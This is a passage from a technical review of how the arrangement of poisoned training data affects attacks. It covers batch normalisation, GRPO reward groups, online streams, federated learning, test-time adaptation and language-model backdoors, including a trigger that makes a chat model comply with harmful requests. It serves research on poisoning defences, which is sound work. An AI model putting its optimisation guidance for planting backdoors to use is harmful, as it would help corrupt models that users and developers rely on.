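mean = 10ρ

variance = 1 + 100ρ(1 − ρ)

At a density of 10%, the mean is 1 and the variance is 10, so σ is 3.2. A clean value of 0 becomes −0.32, and two clean values that were 1 apart end up 0.32 apart. The clean samples are therefore much harder to tell apart in later layers. The layer also divides the gradients passing back through it by 3.2, which reduces how much the model can learn from the clean samples through this channel.

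The variance is greatest at a density of one half, where it reaches 26. In a fully poisoned batch it returns to 1. Normalisation then subtracts the mean of 10, which removes the shift that made the poison unusual and leaves the samples with mean 0 and variance 1, as in an ordinary clean batch. A mixed batch can therefore do harm by distorting its clean samples, while a fully poisoned batch has none to distort. The full batch can still damage the model through its gradient.

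An experiment on altered test images supports the second half of this argument. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier got 7% of adversarially altered images right when it used the mean and variance stored during training, and 69% when it used statistics from a batch of altered images. The images were attacks on a finished model, not poisoned training data, but normalising them together seems to have cancelled part of the disturbance in the same way.

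The distortion matters most directly in test-time adaptation, where many methods normalise users' inputs with the statistics of the current batch. In most of its experiments, *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* designed malicious inputs to exploit these statistics, treating the learned parameters as fixed. Su and colleagues object that inputs tailored to one batch may disturb the predictions for that batch without damaging the adaptation process. The number of malicious inputs may matter as well as their share. *MedBN* (2024) held the share at about 20% and found that attacks became harder as the batch got smaller, because the attacker controlled fewer inputs.

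None of this applies to layer normalisation, which most language models use, because it computes its statistics within each sample.

### How far one batch moves the stored averages

A model that has finished training usually doesn't normalise with batch statistics. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, uses fixed population statistics instead, so that the output depends only on the input. In practice, programs often keep running averages of the batch means and variances during training. With a common setting, each new batch has a weight of 0.1:

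new stored mean = 0.9 × old stored mean + 0.1 × batch mean

The stored variance follows the same rule. The table applies this rule to the channel above, with the running budget of 100 poisoned samples. The last two columns give the stored values just after the final poisoned batch.

| Arrangement | Batch mean | Batch variance | Stored mean | Stored variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
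| One batch of 100 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten consecutive batches, 10 in each | 1 | 10 | 0.65 | 6.9 |
| Every batch, 1 in each | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

One full batch moves the stored mean by one standard deviation. The error then fades at the same rate as the parameter's shift in the worked example, because the two rules have the same form.

The full batch leaves the stored variance unchanged, because the variance within that batch is normal. Dispersed poison doubles the stored variance while the poisoning continues, and the deployed model then shrinks every value in the channel by about 30%. The ten consecutive batches do the most damage here if training stops right after them.

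*Batch Normalization* also describes computing the statistics after training by averaging over many training batches. A batch full of poisoned samples then gets no extra weight for arriving last. Over the 100 batches of the running example, both extreme arrangements give a stored mean of 0.1, but only spreading the samples out raises the variance. A developer who suspects a late poisoned batch can correct much of the error in the stored statistics by recomputing them on clean data, though this does not undo changes to the learned parameters.

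### GRPO and the share of poisoned answers in a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a language model on groups of generated answers to the same prompt. A checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

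Suppose a share p of the answers are poisoned and earn 1, perhaps because they contain unwanted text alongside a correct result, while all the others earn 0. Then

mean reward = p

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p))

advantage of each poisoned answer = (1 − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

combined push = p × √((1 − p) ÷ p) = √(p(1 − p))

The combined push from the poisoned answers in a group is greatest when they make up half of it (p = 0.5), where it equals 0.5. It is 0.4 when they make up a fifth, because each has a larger advantage but there are fewer of them. Above half, each answer's advantage shrinks faster than their number grows. The push is zero when all the answers are poisoned, because the group then has no lower-scoring answers to compare them with.

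*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that the unrewarded answers receive an equal and opposite push. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the whole update for a prompt equals this standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the rewarded and unrewarded answers. In Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, the push becomes p(1 − p), which still peaks at one half but falls off faster on either side. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward, so a group full of rewarded poison has no effect there either.

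Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied decentralised GRPO in *Hail to the Thief*. In this setup, separate computers exchange answers and each trains its own model on them. They made the same calculation for groups of 12 to 32 answers and also found that the effect was strongest when about half the answers were poisoned. It was still fairly strong at one fifth. When they assumed that honest answers also earned some reward, the poison had less effect and the attacker needed a larger share of the answers.

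If half of the honest answers also earn a reward of 1, the rewarded share of the group rises to (1 + p) ÷ 2, where p is the poisoned share. The push towards the poisoned answers becomes p√((1 − p) ÷ (1 + p)). The poisoned share that gives the greatest push rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the greatest push falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Poisoning half of a group is the best choice within that group when the attacker has no limit on poisoned answers, but not necessarily when the number is fixed. With only 12 poisoned answers and groups of 12, the attacker gets a larger total effect by spreading them across groups.

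| Arrangement of 12 poisoned answers | Total push if honest answers all earn 0 | Total push if half of them earn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One group, 12 poisoned | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups, 6 in each | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Four groups, 3 in each | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| Twelve groups, 1 in each | 3.32 | 0.92 |

Spreading the poisoned samples out helps the attacker most on hard prompts. If every honest answer in a group fails, the group would normally produce no update, so a single rewarded poisoned answer becomes the only one the model learns to prefer. From recorded success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, though only the all-wrong groups give the attacker this opportunity.

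Blagoev and colleagues' experiments do not test the ranking in the table, because the total number of poisoned answers fell along with the poisoned share. When every computer contributed to every group, attacks failed at very low poisoned shares. When each computer answered its own prompts, so that the attacker controlled whole groups, a lower share made little difference. The experiments also used Adam, which rescales the gradients, so the model may not have changed in proportion to them.

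## Experiments on data streams, where clustered poison often did more harm

A model that learns from a stream usually trains on each example once, in order of arrival. The data isn't shuffled later, so an attacker who controls when poisoned samples arrive can keep them together. Several experiments on streams found that clustered poison did more harm, but only some of them kept the number of poisoned samples fixed and changed nothing except their arrangement.

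### Choosing which examples in a stream to alter

Wang and Chaudhuri came closest to a direct comparison. They trained a linear classifier to separate two classes, updating it after every example in a stream of 400. Their four datasets contained artificial two-dimensional points, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and non-spam emails. The classifier had already trained on separate data before the stream began, and its accuracy was above 90% without poisoning. The learner forced every example into a fixed range, so the attacker could not succeed with one extreme outlier.

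The attacker could alter K of the 400 examples. There are too many ways to choose K positions to test them all, so Wang and Chaudhuri wrote three attacks that search the stream differently. Their greedy incremental attack calculates how much a small change to each example would affect the attacker's objective, alters the example with the largest effect, and repeats until it has altered K examples. Their interval attack alters K consecutive examples, trying many starting points and keeping the most harmful one.

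The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block of examples at the start, to teach the classifier a false rule, and then alters more at equal intervals through the rest of the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri tried giving the opening block 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the budget and kept whichever share did the most harm. At 0%, the attack is the same as dispersed poisoning.

Wang and Chaudhuri scored the attacks in two ways. If a company trains on a stream and then deploys the result, only the final classifier counts, and the greedy and consecutive-run attacks did best overall on this measure. If the classifier makes predictions throughout the stream, as a tool that forecasts market prices might, every intermediate version counts, and the teach-and-reinforce attack did best overall. The paper presents accuracies as curves, each averaged over eight runs, with no table of values, so the ranking of the attacks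 is easier to use than the size of the gaps between them.

Two details make the result for the final classifier more convincing. The greedy attack could place poison anywhere in the stream, yet the positions it chose were highly concentrated. With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, the teach-and-reinforce attack most often worked best with 0% of its poison in the opening block. In those cases all its poison was evenly spaced, and it usually did less harm than a consecutive run with the same K.

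This agrees with the earlier break-even calculation, in which late poison does more harm because fewer clean updates follow it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.005, as it was for three of the four datasets, the loss has a curvature of 1, and each altered example has a gradient of 1. The final shift is 0.18 if the attacker alters the last 40 of 400 examples, and 0.09 if the attacker alters every tenth example. Altering 40 consecutive examples therefore moves the classifier twice as far as spreading them out, but only if they come at the end.

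These results assume the strong attacker described earlier, who knows the whole stream in advance. Wang and Chaudhuri also tested attackers who ignored the order of the stream. One replaced examples at random positions with poison designed for ordinary offline training, and another only flipped labels, at the start, at the end or at random positions. Neither did as well as the best attack that used the order, even when the flipped labels were clustered at the start or end. Clustering alone was therefore not enough, and the attacker also had to design the altered examples well.

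### How the learning rate moved the best position

The best place for a cluster depended on the learning rate schedule. Wang and Chaudhuri tried a constant rate, a rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples processed (slow decay), and a rate inversely proportional to the number itself (fast decay). When only the final classifier counted, the greedy and consecutive-run attacks placed the poison near the end of the stream under the constant and slow-decay schedules, but at the start under fast decay.

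If the learning rate falls over time, an early example moves the classifier further than a late one, but more updates follow that can undo the movement. The table gives the shift that remains at the end of the stream for the learning rates that Wang and Chaudhuri used on the handwritten digits, again with a curvature of 1 and one altered example with a gradient of 1.

| Schedule | Learning rate, first to last example | Altered first example | Altered 200th example | Altered last example |
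|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005 throughout | 0.0007 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| Slow decay | 0.1 to 0.005 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 | 0.0050 |
| Fast decay | 0.25 to 0.0006 | 0.061 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |

The largest shift in each row occurs where the attacks tended to place their poison. Under fast decay, the learning rate falls so quickly that later updates are too small to repair the early damage. The largest shift under fast decay is about 12 times the largest under the other schedules, which fits Wang and Chaudhuri's finding that all three attacks worked better against fast decay.

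Whether the calculation matches the pattern depends on the curvature. Under slow decay, the last position beats the first only if the curvature is above about 0.8. Under fast decay, the first position is best up to a curvature of 4. Wang and Chaudhuri's penalty on large parameters contributes 0.4 to the curvature, and the data contribute the rest. Because Wang and Chaudhuri do not report the data's contribution, the calculation is a plausible explanation of the pattern but not a test of it.

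When damage to every intermediate classifier counted, the consecutive-run attack moved its poison to the start under all three schedules, because early damage affects more of the later versions. The best mixture of an early block and evenly spaced poison to reinforce it varied with the data. Under slow decay, the attack on the two image datasets most often used no opening block, so evenly spaced poison was the best choice the search found. On the spam emails and artificial points, it most often put 75% of the budget into the opening block.

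A defender therefore needs to know when the model will be used as well as when the poison might arrive. A late cluster is the greater worry for a model that trains at a steady rate and is deployed once, but poison that returns at intervals may cause more total errors in a model that is used continuously. However, these experiments used small linear classifiers, and Wang and Chaudhuri left neural networks for later work.

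### A long preparation and one damaging batch

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, attacked a neural network that keeps training on live data while its operator watches the accuracy. If each poisoned batch lowered accuracy a little, the operator could stop the training in time, so the researchers split the attack into two stages. During an accumulative phase, the attacker alters many batches while leaving accuracy nearly unchanged. A single "trigger batch" of training data, unrelated to the trigger of a backdoor, then breaks the model.

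The method relies on the direction of gradients. One update on the trigger batch changes the loss on other data by about

−learning rate × (gradient on the other data · gradient on the trigger batch)

The dot means that the two gradients are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up. In an unpoisoned model, the gradients on two clean batches mostly agree, so the product is positive and the update lowers the loss. If the product is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.2. The accumulative phase moves the parameters to values where the product is strongly negative. If the product is −20, an update with the same learning rate would raise the loss by about 2, even if the trigger batch is clean.

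The attacker designs each altered batch so that its gradient roughly agrees with the gradient of the clean batch, which keeps accuracy up, but also pushes the parameters towards the vulnerable place. Designing that push requires the derivative of a product of gradients, so the attacker needs access to the current model. The calculation isn't especially slow. Pang and colleagues put the extra computation at two to five times that of running the model forwards.

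Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network trained on clean data for 40 epochs, or 20,000 updates with batches of 100. In the online learning simulation, the attacker could change only the images, and only slightly. The table gives accuracy just before and after the final batch, for the largest changes allowed.

| Attack with altered images | Accuracy before the last batch | Accuracy after it |
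|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch, no preparation | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Preparation, then a fixed poisoned batch | 81.2% | 74.3% |
| Preparation, with the poisoned batch improved throughout | 81.2% | 70.1% |

Preparation increased the drop from about 3 points to 11. Another variant increased it to 12, but it raised the optimiser's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 during preparation, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do.

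The headline result is a much larger drop in accuracy, from 82.1% to 27.7% in one update. It comes from the simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker altered the gradients that clients send to the server rather than the images. The attacker prepared the model over 1,000 updates, which lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The final batch, which triggered the drop, was clean.

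For comparison, Pang and colleagues sent a single poisoned batch to an unprepared model. With gradients limited to a length of 10, as in the headline test, the batch cut accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. With no limit and a gradient enlarged enough, the same attack left accuracy at 10.2%, about what random guessing would achieve with ten categories. Preparation therefore helps when something limits the damage a single update can do, but an attacker who can send gradients of any size doesn't need it.

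### Whether the preparation counts towards the budget

The accumulative attack requires the attacker to alter far more than one batch, although it can look like concentrated poisoning because one batch causes nearly all the visible damage. In the 1,000 updates before that trigger batch, the model trains on 100,000 images, or two passes over the 50,000 training images. The trigger batch holds 100. If every sample whose effect the attacker manipulates counts as poisoned, at least 99.9% of the poisoned samples come before the trigger batch, and all of them do when the trigger batch is clean.

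Pang and colleagues count the preparation too, dividing the two altered epochs by the total of 42 to get 4.76% of the data fed to the model. The attack is best understood as a long run of poisoned batches with a sudden result. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) also supports this reading, describing the attack as spreading its effect over many states of the model so that no single alteration stands out.

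The main comparison therefore does not hold the budget fixed, because it compares one poisoned batch without preparation with 1,000 manipulated updates followed by a clean batch. A matched test would let an ordinary attacker manipulate 1,000 updates too, or scatter the same number of manipulated updates through the earlier training. Pang and colleagues did neither, so their results cannot show that a cluster does more harm than the same poison spread out.

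They varied the poison density during the attack. The final drop in accuracy was 12.0 points when they altered every image in each batch and 6.2 points when they altered only a tenth of them. A tenth of the altered images caused about half the drop, which suggests that each one did more harm when the poison was spread thinly over many batches. However, the starting accuracy differed between the two tests (78.0% and 81.4%), and the drop did not change smoothly at the densities in between.

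The length of the preparation also mattered, but an attacker can shorten it by poisoning the final trigger batch. In the federated simulation, accuracy was 34.4% after 200 prepared updates and a poisoned trigger batch, compared with 41.7% after 500 prepared updates and a clean one. The two parts of the attack seem to reinforce each other, and neither clustering nor spreading alone describes it well.

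### Clean data in a harmful order

Batch composition can harm a model even when nobody alters a sample. Shumailov and colleagues used only genuine data in the data-loader attacks described earlier. They trained a small substitute model alongside the real one and ranked the samples from easy to hard by the substitute's loss. They then arranged the data by this ranking, for instance from lowest to highest loss, or by alternating between the two ends of the list.

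They compared two kinds of rearrangement. In the milder one, the attacker changed only the order of the batches and left each batch's original random contents alone. In the other, the attacker sorted the individual samples so that those with similar losses ended up in the same batch. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 32, normal training reached a test accuracy of 90.5%. Reordering whole batches lowered it to 78–80%, and sorting the samples lowered it to 26–31%.

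Even these low figures understate the harm from sorting. They are for the best model from each run, which came from the first epoch, before the attacker had finished collecting data and begun to sort it. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

In the runs above, reordering whole batches did harm at least partly because the attacker kept supplying the data collected in the first epoch. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new data every epoch and reordered only the batches, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 90.3% with batches of 32, so the order of otherwise random batches had almost no effect. Sorting individual samples was still very harmful with new data, and one sorting rule cut accuracy to 35.2%.

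The results on news articles were less uniform. Reordering whole batches made almost no difference to a text classifier that normally reached 90.9% accuracy. Sorting the samples lowered its accuracy to between 56.5% and 89.2%, depending on the sorting rule. So the danger varies with the model and with how the attacker groups the samples, and a test of only one grouping rule could miss it.

These experiments partly support the idea that concentrated poison does more harm, by showing that which samples share a batch can matter much more than the order in which ordinary batches arrive. They are weaker evidence about a fixed number of poisoned samples, because the attacker rearranged the entire dataset epoch after epoch and the experiments did not test a dispersed version of the attack. A sorted dataset also produces thousands of unbalanced batches, whereas an attacker with 100 poisoned samples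 can fill only one batch of 100.

Shumailov and colleagues also tried a shorter attack, closer to a burst. They trained a classifier normally, interfered with the data order during the tenth epoch only, and then returned to random order. In one version, they sorted whole batches from low to high loss, and accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100. Clean training therefore does not always undo a disturbance as quickly as it does in a one-parameter model.

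Shumailov and colleagues also found that a short run of batches chosen by an attacker can be enough to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier. The attacker filled each batch with genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a trigger. The researchers had planned for 80 of these batches, but most models had learned the trigger after three to five. They did not test whether spreading the same images over more batches would have worked better, and position effects in language models are more complicated.

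### Early and late poison in federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker's corresponding choice is which round to take part in. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats the point at which the attack enters training as one of the conditions that affect targeted poisoning. Late poison should outlast early poison, because honest clients have fewer rounds left to repair the shared model.

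A late attack has an advantage only if training ends. A phone keyboard that keeps learning has no last round, so more honest updates eventually follow every attack. The operator might still release a copy of the model to users before those updates have repaired the damage. For such a system, the time between an attack and the next release may matter more than when in training the attack occurs.

Large gradients near the start of training, or a falling learning rate, could also make the effects of early poison last longer than this argument implies. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that late poison does more harm to a model trained at a steady learning rate, but the assumption needs testing on the particular system.

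Random selection of clients makes it difficult for an attacker to time poisoned updates precisely. Suppose the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server picks 10 clients at random for each round. On average, one of the attacker's clients takes part in each round, and the chance that five or more do is about 1 in 1,500. Random selection therefore spreads the attacker's clients across rounds, much as shuffling spreads out poisoned files, unless the attacker controls a large share of the clients or can influence the selection.

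Pang and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker, who can interfere in every round of the preparation without controlling every client. Because the server adds the clients' gradients together, a malicious client can calculate the total the attack requires, subtract the honest clients' contributions, and send the difference. It has to know what the honest clients will send. It may also have to send a very large gradient, which would not work if the server limited the size of each contribution.

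### Regular attacks and bursts in test-time adaptation

Su and colleagues compared the two kinds of timing in test-time adaptation, with the attacker's budget fixed at 50% of all inputs. In their uniform scheme, the attacker returns at regular intervals, so "the poisoned minibatch is uniformly present in the test data stream". In their non-uniform scheme, the attacker uses the budget within a short period.

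The paper's general formula puts malicious and benign inputs in the same batch, but the paper describes both schemes as poisoned batches placed among benign ones. The comparison therefore seems to be about how close together the poisoned batches are, not how much of each batch is poisoned. It resembles the earlier contrast between ten consecutive batches and ten evenly spaced ones. With half of the inputs poisoned, even the uniform attacker would supply every other batch, so the benign inputs have little chance to repair the model between attacks.

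Su and colleagues designed two attacks. Their high-entropy attack alters inputs so that the model spreads its prediction evenly over all the wrong classes (entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is). Their low-entropy attack makes the model confident in one wrong class, and balances the choice of wrong classes across inputs so that none dominates. The table shows the share of benign inputs that the models misclassified. The test images are photographs degraded by effects such as noise and blur. The figures are averages over seven adaptation methods for the CIFAR sets and four for ImageNet-C, and the brackets show the increase over the same scheme with no attack.

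| Test images | Attack | Error, uniform | Error, non-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | None | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR10-C | High-entropy | 36.3% (+18.0) | 36.8% (+18.9) |
| CIFAR10-C | Low-entropy | 35.6% (+17.3) | 36.4% (+18.6) |
| CIFAR100-C | None | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR100-C | High-entropy | 53.7% (+15.9) | 55.0% (+16.7) |
| CIFAR100-C | Low-entropy | 48.7% (+10.9) | 47.7% (+9.5) |
| ImageNet-C | None | 60.3% | 58.6% |
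| ImageNet-C | High-entropy | 68.0% (+7.7) | 68.1% (+9.5) |
| ImageNet-C | Low-entropy | 64.0% (+3.7) | 63.9% (+5.3) |

Su and colleagues conclude that non-uniform attacks, which send poison in bursts, generally succeed more often, probably because consecutive poison skews the model's updates more. But the margins are small. On CIFAR10-C, the burst added about half a point of error for the high-entropy attack and less than one point for the low-entropy attack. On CIFAR100-C, the low-entropy attack worked better when its batches were evenly spaced.

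The error with no attack also differed between the schemes, by as much as 1.7 points on ImageNet-C, so the raw errors are not quite comparable. Su and colleagues made 15 comparisons, testing five attacks under both schemes on all three sets of images. The non-uniform scheme had the higher error in 11 of them, and the larger rise over its own no-attack error in 13, so the evidence that bursts do more harm is somewhat stronger after subtracting this baseline. But the comparisons share models and images, and Su and colleagues report one figure for each condition with no measure of variation between runs, so differences of half a point could be chance.

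Averages also hide large differences in both directions. When the low-entropy attack came in a burst on CIFAR10-C, the error of one adaptation method, EATA, rose from 45.2% to 51.0%, while the error of another, RPL, fell from 52.0% to 46.7%. The largest increase from a burst on those images was with an adapted version of Cong and colleagues' attack, where RPL's error rose from 22.4% to 32.3%. Someone who runs a particular adaptation method would learn more from a test of that method than from the average.

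The bursts' advantage is a little surprising. Su and colleagues measured errors on benign inputs throughout the stream, and under a similar measure in Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the best attacks usually spaced out at least some of their poison. One possible reason for the difference is that test-time adaptation has no correct labels. Labelled benign inputs pull a linear classifier back towards the right answers, but a damaged model that adapts to its own predictions may reinforce its mistakes. The definition of the non-uniform scheme also does not specify where in the stream the burst falls, and an early burst would affect more benign inputs than a late one.

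The 50% budget limits how far the result applies, since few attackers could supply half of a busy service's traffic. Su and colleagues also tested budgets of 10% and 20%, but only with regularly spaced poison. Even at 10%, the high-entropy attack raised the error of TENT, a simple adaptation method that makes predictions more confident, from 20.7% to 39.2%. A burst might have a larger relative advantage at a small budget, since regularly spaced poison would leave long benign stretches, but the model could also recover from a burst more easily.

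### Two comparisons that do not match the budgets

Some other experiments on test-time adaptation varied the amount of poison as well as its timing, so they don't isolate the effect of timing. Cong and colleagues attacked test-time training, a method that adapts to one image at a time. Ten poisoned images cut the model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. In another test, they poisoned 10% of the inputs and accuracy fell by only 6.1 points.

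This result shows that a few consecutive updates can badly damage a model of this kind. Su and colleagues describe the original attack as delivering all its poison before the ordinary inputs arrive, which would make the ten images a cluster at the start. But its budget matches that of the thinly spread poison only if the stream contains exactly 100 inputs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the damage came from the timing.

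Nguyen and Nguyen varied the attacker's share of each batch. Their attack makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger. With the share fixed at 50%, the attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the adaptation method and the trigger. The average success rate was about 60% when they drew each batch's share at random between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when they made shares near 10% more likely.

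An uneven supply of poison seems to have weakened the attack, but the attacker also supplied less poison in total. A share drawn uniformly between 10% and 50% averages 30%, about two fifths less than in the fixed test, and the skewed draw reduced the total further. A test of timing alone would compare the varying shares with a constant share of 30%.

A batch made up entirely of poison contains no victim's input, so packing the same number of poisoned samples into a few full batches could not affect this attack's intended targets at that moment, even if it damaged the model for later users. A burst of poison helps this kind of attack only if the victim's input arrives during it.

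## Experiments in which spread poison did more harm

Spreading the poison out usually seems to work better for planting a backdoor in a language model. The largest experiments are in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 models from scratch and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

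With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the amount of training text ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 100, it failed at every model size. Charts Anthropic published with the results show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

There were so few poisoned documents in so much text that nearly every one was probably alone in its batch. These runs show that dispersed poison works, but all 72 models received their poison at random positions, so we can't tell from them whether it works better than a cluster. Souly and colleagues compared different arrangements in smaller experiments.

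### Density and spacing in a half-trained model

For the first comparison, Souly and colleagues took an open language model, Pythia-6.9B, from the midpoint of its original training and trained it for 100 more updates. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the 1,024 samples in a batch, and used a poisoned batch at every update, every second update or every fifth update.

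At a given density of poisoned samples within a batch, reaching the same attack success rate took about the same number of poisoned samples whether the poisoned batches came one after another or had four clean batches between them. With denser batches, it took more poisoned samples but slightly fewer updates.

In the one-parameter example, by contrast, closeness in time mattered more than density. Here, a few clean updates seem to have undone very little of the backdoor, which fits the earlier suggestion that clean data rarely conflict with a backdoor. The gaps between poisoned batches were short, though, and the result might not hold if thousands of clean batches separated them.

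All of these arrangements were heavily poisoned. Even the lightest, which poisoned 10% of every fifth batch, used about 2,000 poisoned samples in 100 updates. In a separate test of 300 updates, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of all the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success then depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, and their arrangement made little difference. They expect real attacks to put too few poisoned samples in any one batch for the density effect to be noticeable.

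### Why several updates may teach more than one

Souly and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for further study, that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. A budget of 1,024 samples provides ten poisoned updates at a density of 10%, two at 50% and one at 100%. If each update makes the next more effective, as in the earlier example with two multiplied parameters, the attacker wastes samples by packing them together.

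They also trained Pythia on fully poisoned batches, starting after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of its 143,000 original training updates. From each starting point, the backdoor reached a high success rate after about four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Concentrated poisoning can therefore plant a backdoor, but four batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, and an attacker with only enough for one batch would probably have failed.

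A backdoor can need far fewer samples when each poisoned sample has its own update. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a similar German backdoor and a batch size of one. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000 samples or 100,000. The models and training methods differed, so the gap between 90 samples and 4,096 does not measure the benefit of spreading. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold, for example, cut the number of samples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

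The optimiser could also explain why each poisoned sample did less harm in a dense batch. If training used Adam, a batch with five times the poison would move the model less than five times as far. The number of poisoned updates could then matter more than the number of poisoned samples, even if no update made the next one more effective. Repeating the density test with plain gradient steps would help to separate the two explanations, but the published tests do not do this.

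*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that summarise computer code, found a much larger effect of batch size. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. The paper's explanation, which resembles the successive-steps hypothesis, is that small batches give more separate updates on poisoned samples, with fewer clean samples in each. But larger batches also mean fewer updates in total. If the learning rate stays the same, going from 1 to 32 samples per batch cuts the combined push from clean and poisoned data to about 1/32. The summaries of ordinary code also got worse as the batch size rose, so the models may simply have learned less overall.

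Diluting the poison too much can also weaken the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach language models to answer "Michael" in German. With the size of the training set fixed, a larger poisoned share first raised the rate of German answers and then lowered it. The study also kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and added clean ones, using batches of 128. With 500 poisoned examples, the rate fell as the average number per batch dropped below one. With 1,500, the rate still peaked between 42% and 62% in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples and an average of 0.48 poisoned examples per batch. An attack can therefore succeed with an average of less than one poisoned example per batch if the total number is large.

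*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measured how much of one batch of clean text a language model retained as it trained further on other text. Injecting the batch repeatedly increased retention, but spaced repetition had almost no effect, however long the gaps were. This suggests that spacing does not always make learning last longer, although remembering a particular text is different from learning a rule about a trigger.

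### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues directly tested the effect of the poisoned samples' position in training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. The training data contained harmless instructions, poisoned harmful requests with compliant answers, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The model trained for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 samples in total, with a batch size of 32.

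The researchers either shuffled all the data together or put all the harmful requests, clean and poisoned, at the start or the end of training, so only half of each cluster was poisoned. Spreading the poison throughout training worked best overall. With a constant learning rate, poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned samples, but poison at the start was mostly ineffective.

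Poisoning early in training worked poorly because later clean training removed its effect. After 100,000 clean samples, the attack's success rate was close to zero however many poisoned samples the model had seen. That is about 3,100 updates at a batch size of 32, although the paper gives 32,000.

When the learning rate fell steadily during training, mixed poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end became ineffective. If the rate falls steadily to zero over 10,000 samples, and the last 200 are 100 poisoned requests and 100 clean ones, the average learning rate for those 200 is only 1% of the starting rate. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks on data streams put the poison at the start when the learning rate decayed quickly, but that was a poor option here because clean training removed early poison. An attacker who does not know the learning rate schedule therefore has a good reason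 to spread the samples out.

### The odd result with 20 samples

Twenty poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end. This is surprising because no clean training follows poison at the end.

The number of updates helps explain why the late cluster did less harm than mixed poison. The 20 poisoned samples and 20 clean harmful requests form a cluster of 40, which gives only two updates at a batch size of 32. The same 20 poisoned samples would reach about 19 different batches if they were shuffled through 10,000 samples. But a cluster at the start also gives only two updates, so the number of updates does not explain why it did more harm than a cluster at the end.

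Souly and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on harmless data makes the backdoor harder to learn but does not fully remove one the model has already learned. In support, they found that poison placed late in training needed fewer samples to work when the model had trained on less harmless data beforehand. They do not know how the harmless data cause this resistance, but they describe the result as evidence that the effect of poison depends on the model's earlier training.

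The optimiser may have contributed too. If the program used Adam with β₁ at 0.9, two poisoned gradients at the very end would have produced only about 15% of their full effect on the weights before training stopped, because momentum spreads each gradient's effect over later updates. At the start, Adam corrects for its averages beginning at zero, which gives the first gradients full weight. This could explain why two updates did more at the start than at the end, but not why the amount of harmless training beforehand mattered.

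### How long a backdoor lasts

Clean training did not always erase a backdoor as thoroughly as it did in Llama. In one of their Pythia tests, Souly and colleagues used several combinations of poison density and spacing until the backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time, then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 updates. The success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds for different combinations. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. With only three combinations to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about which one made the backdoor last longest.

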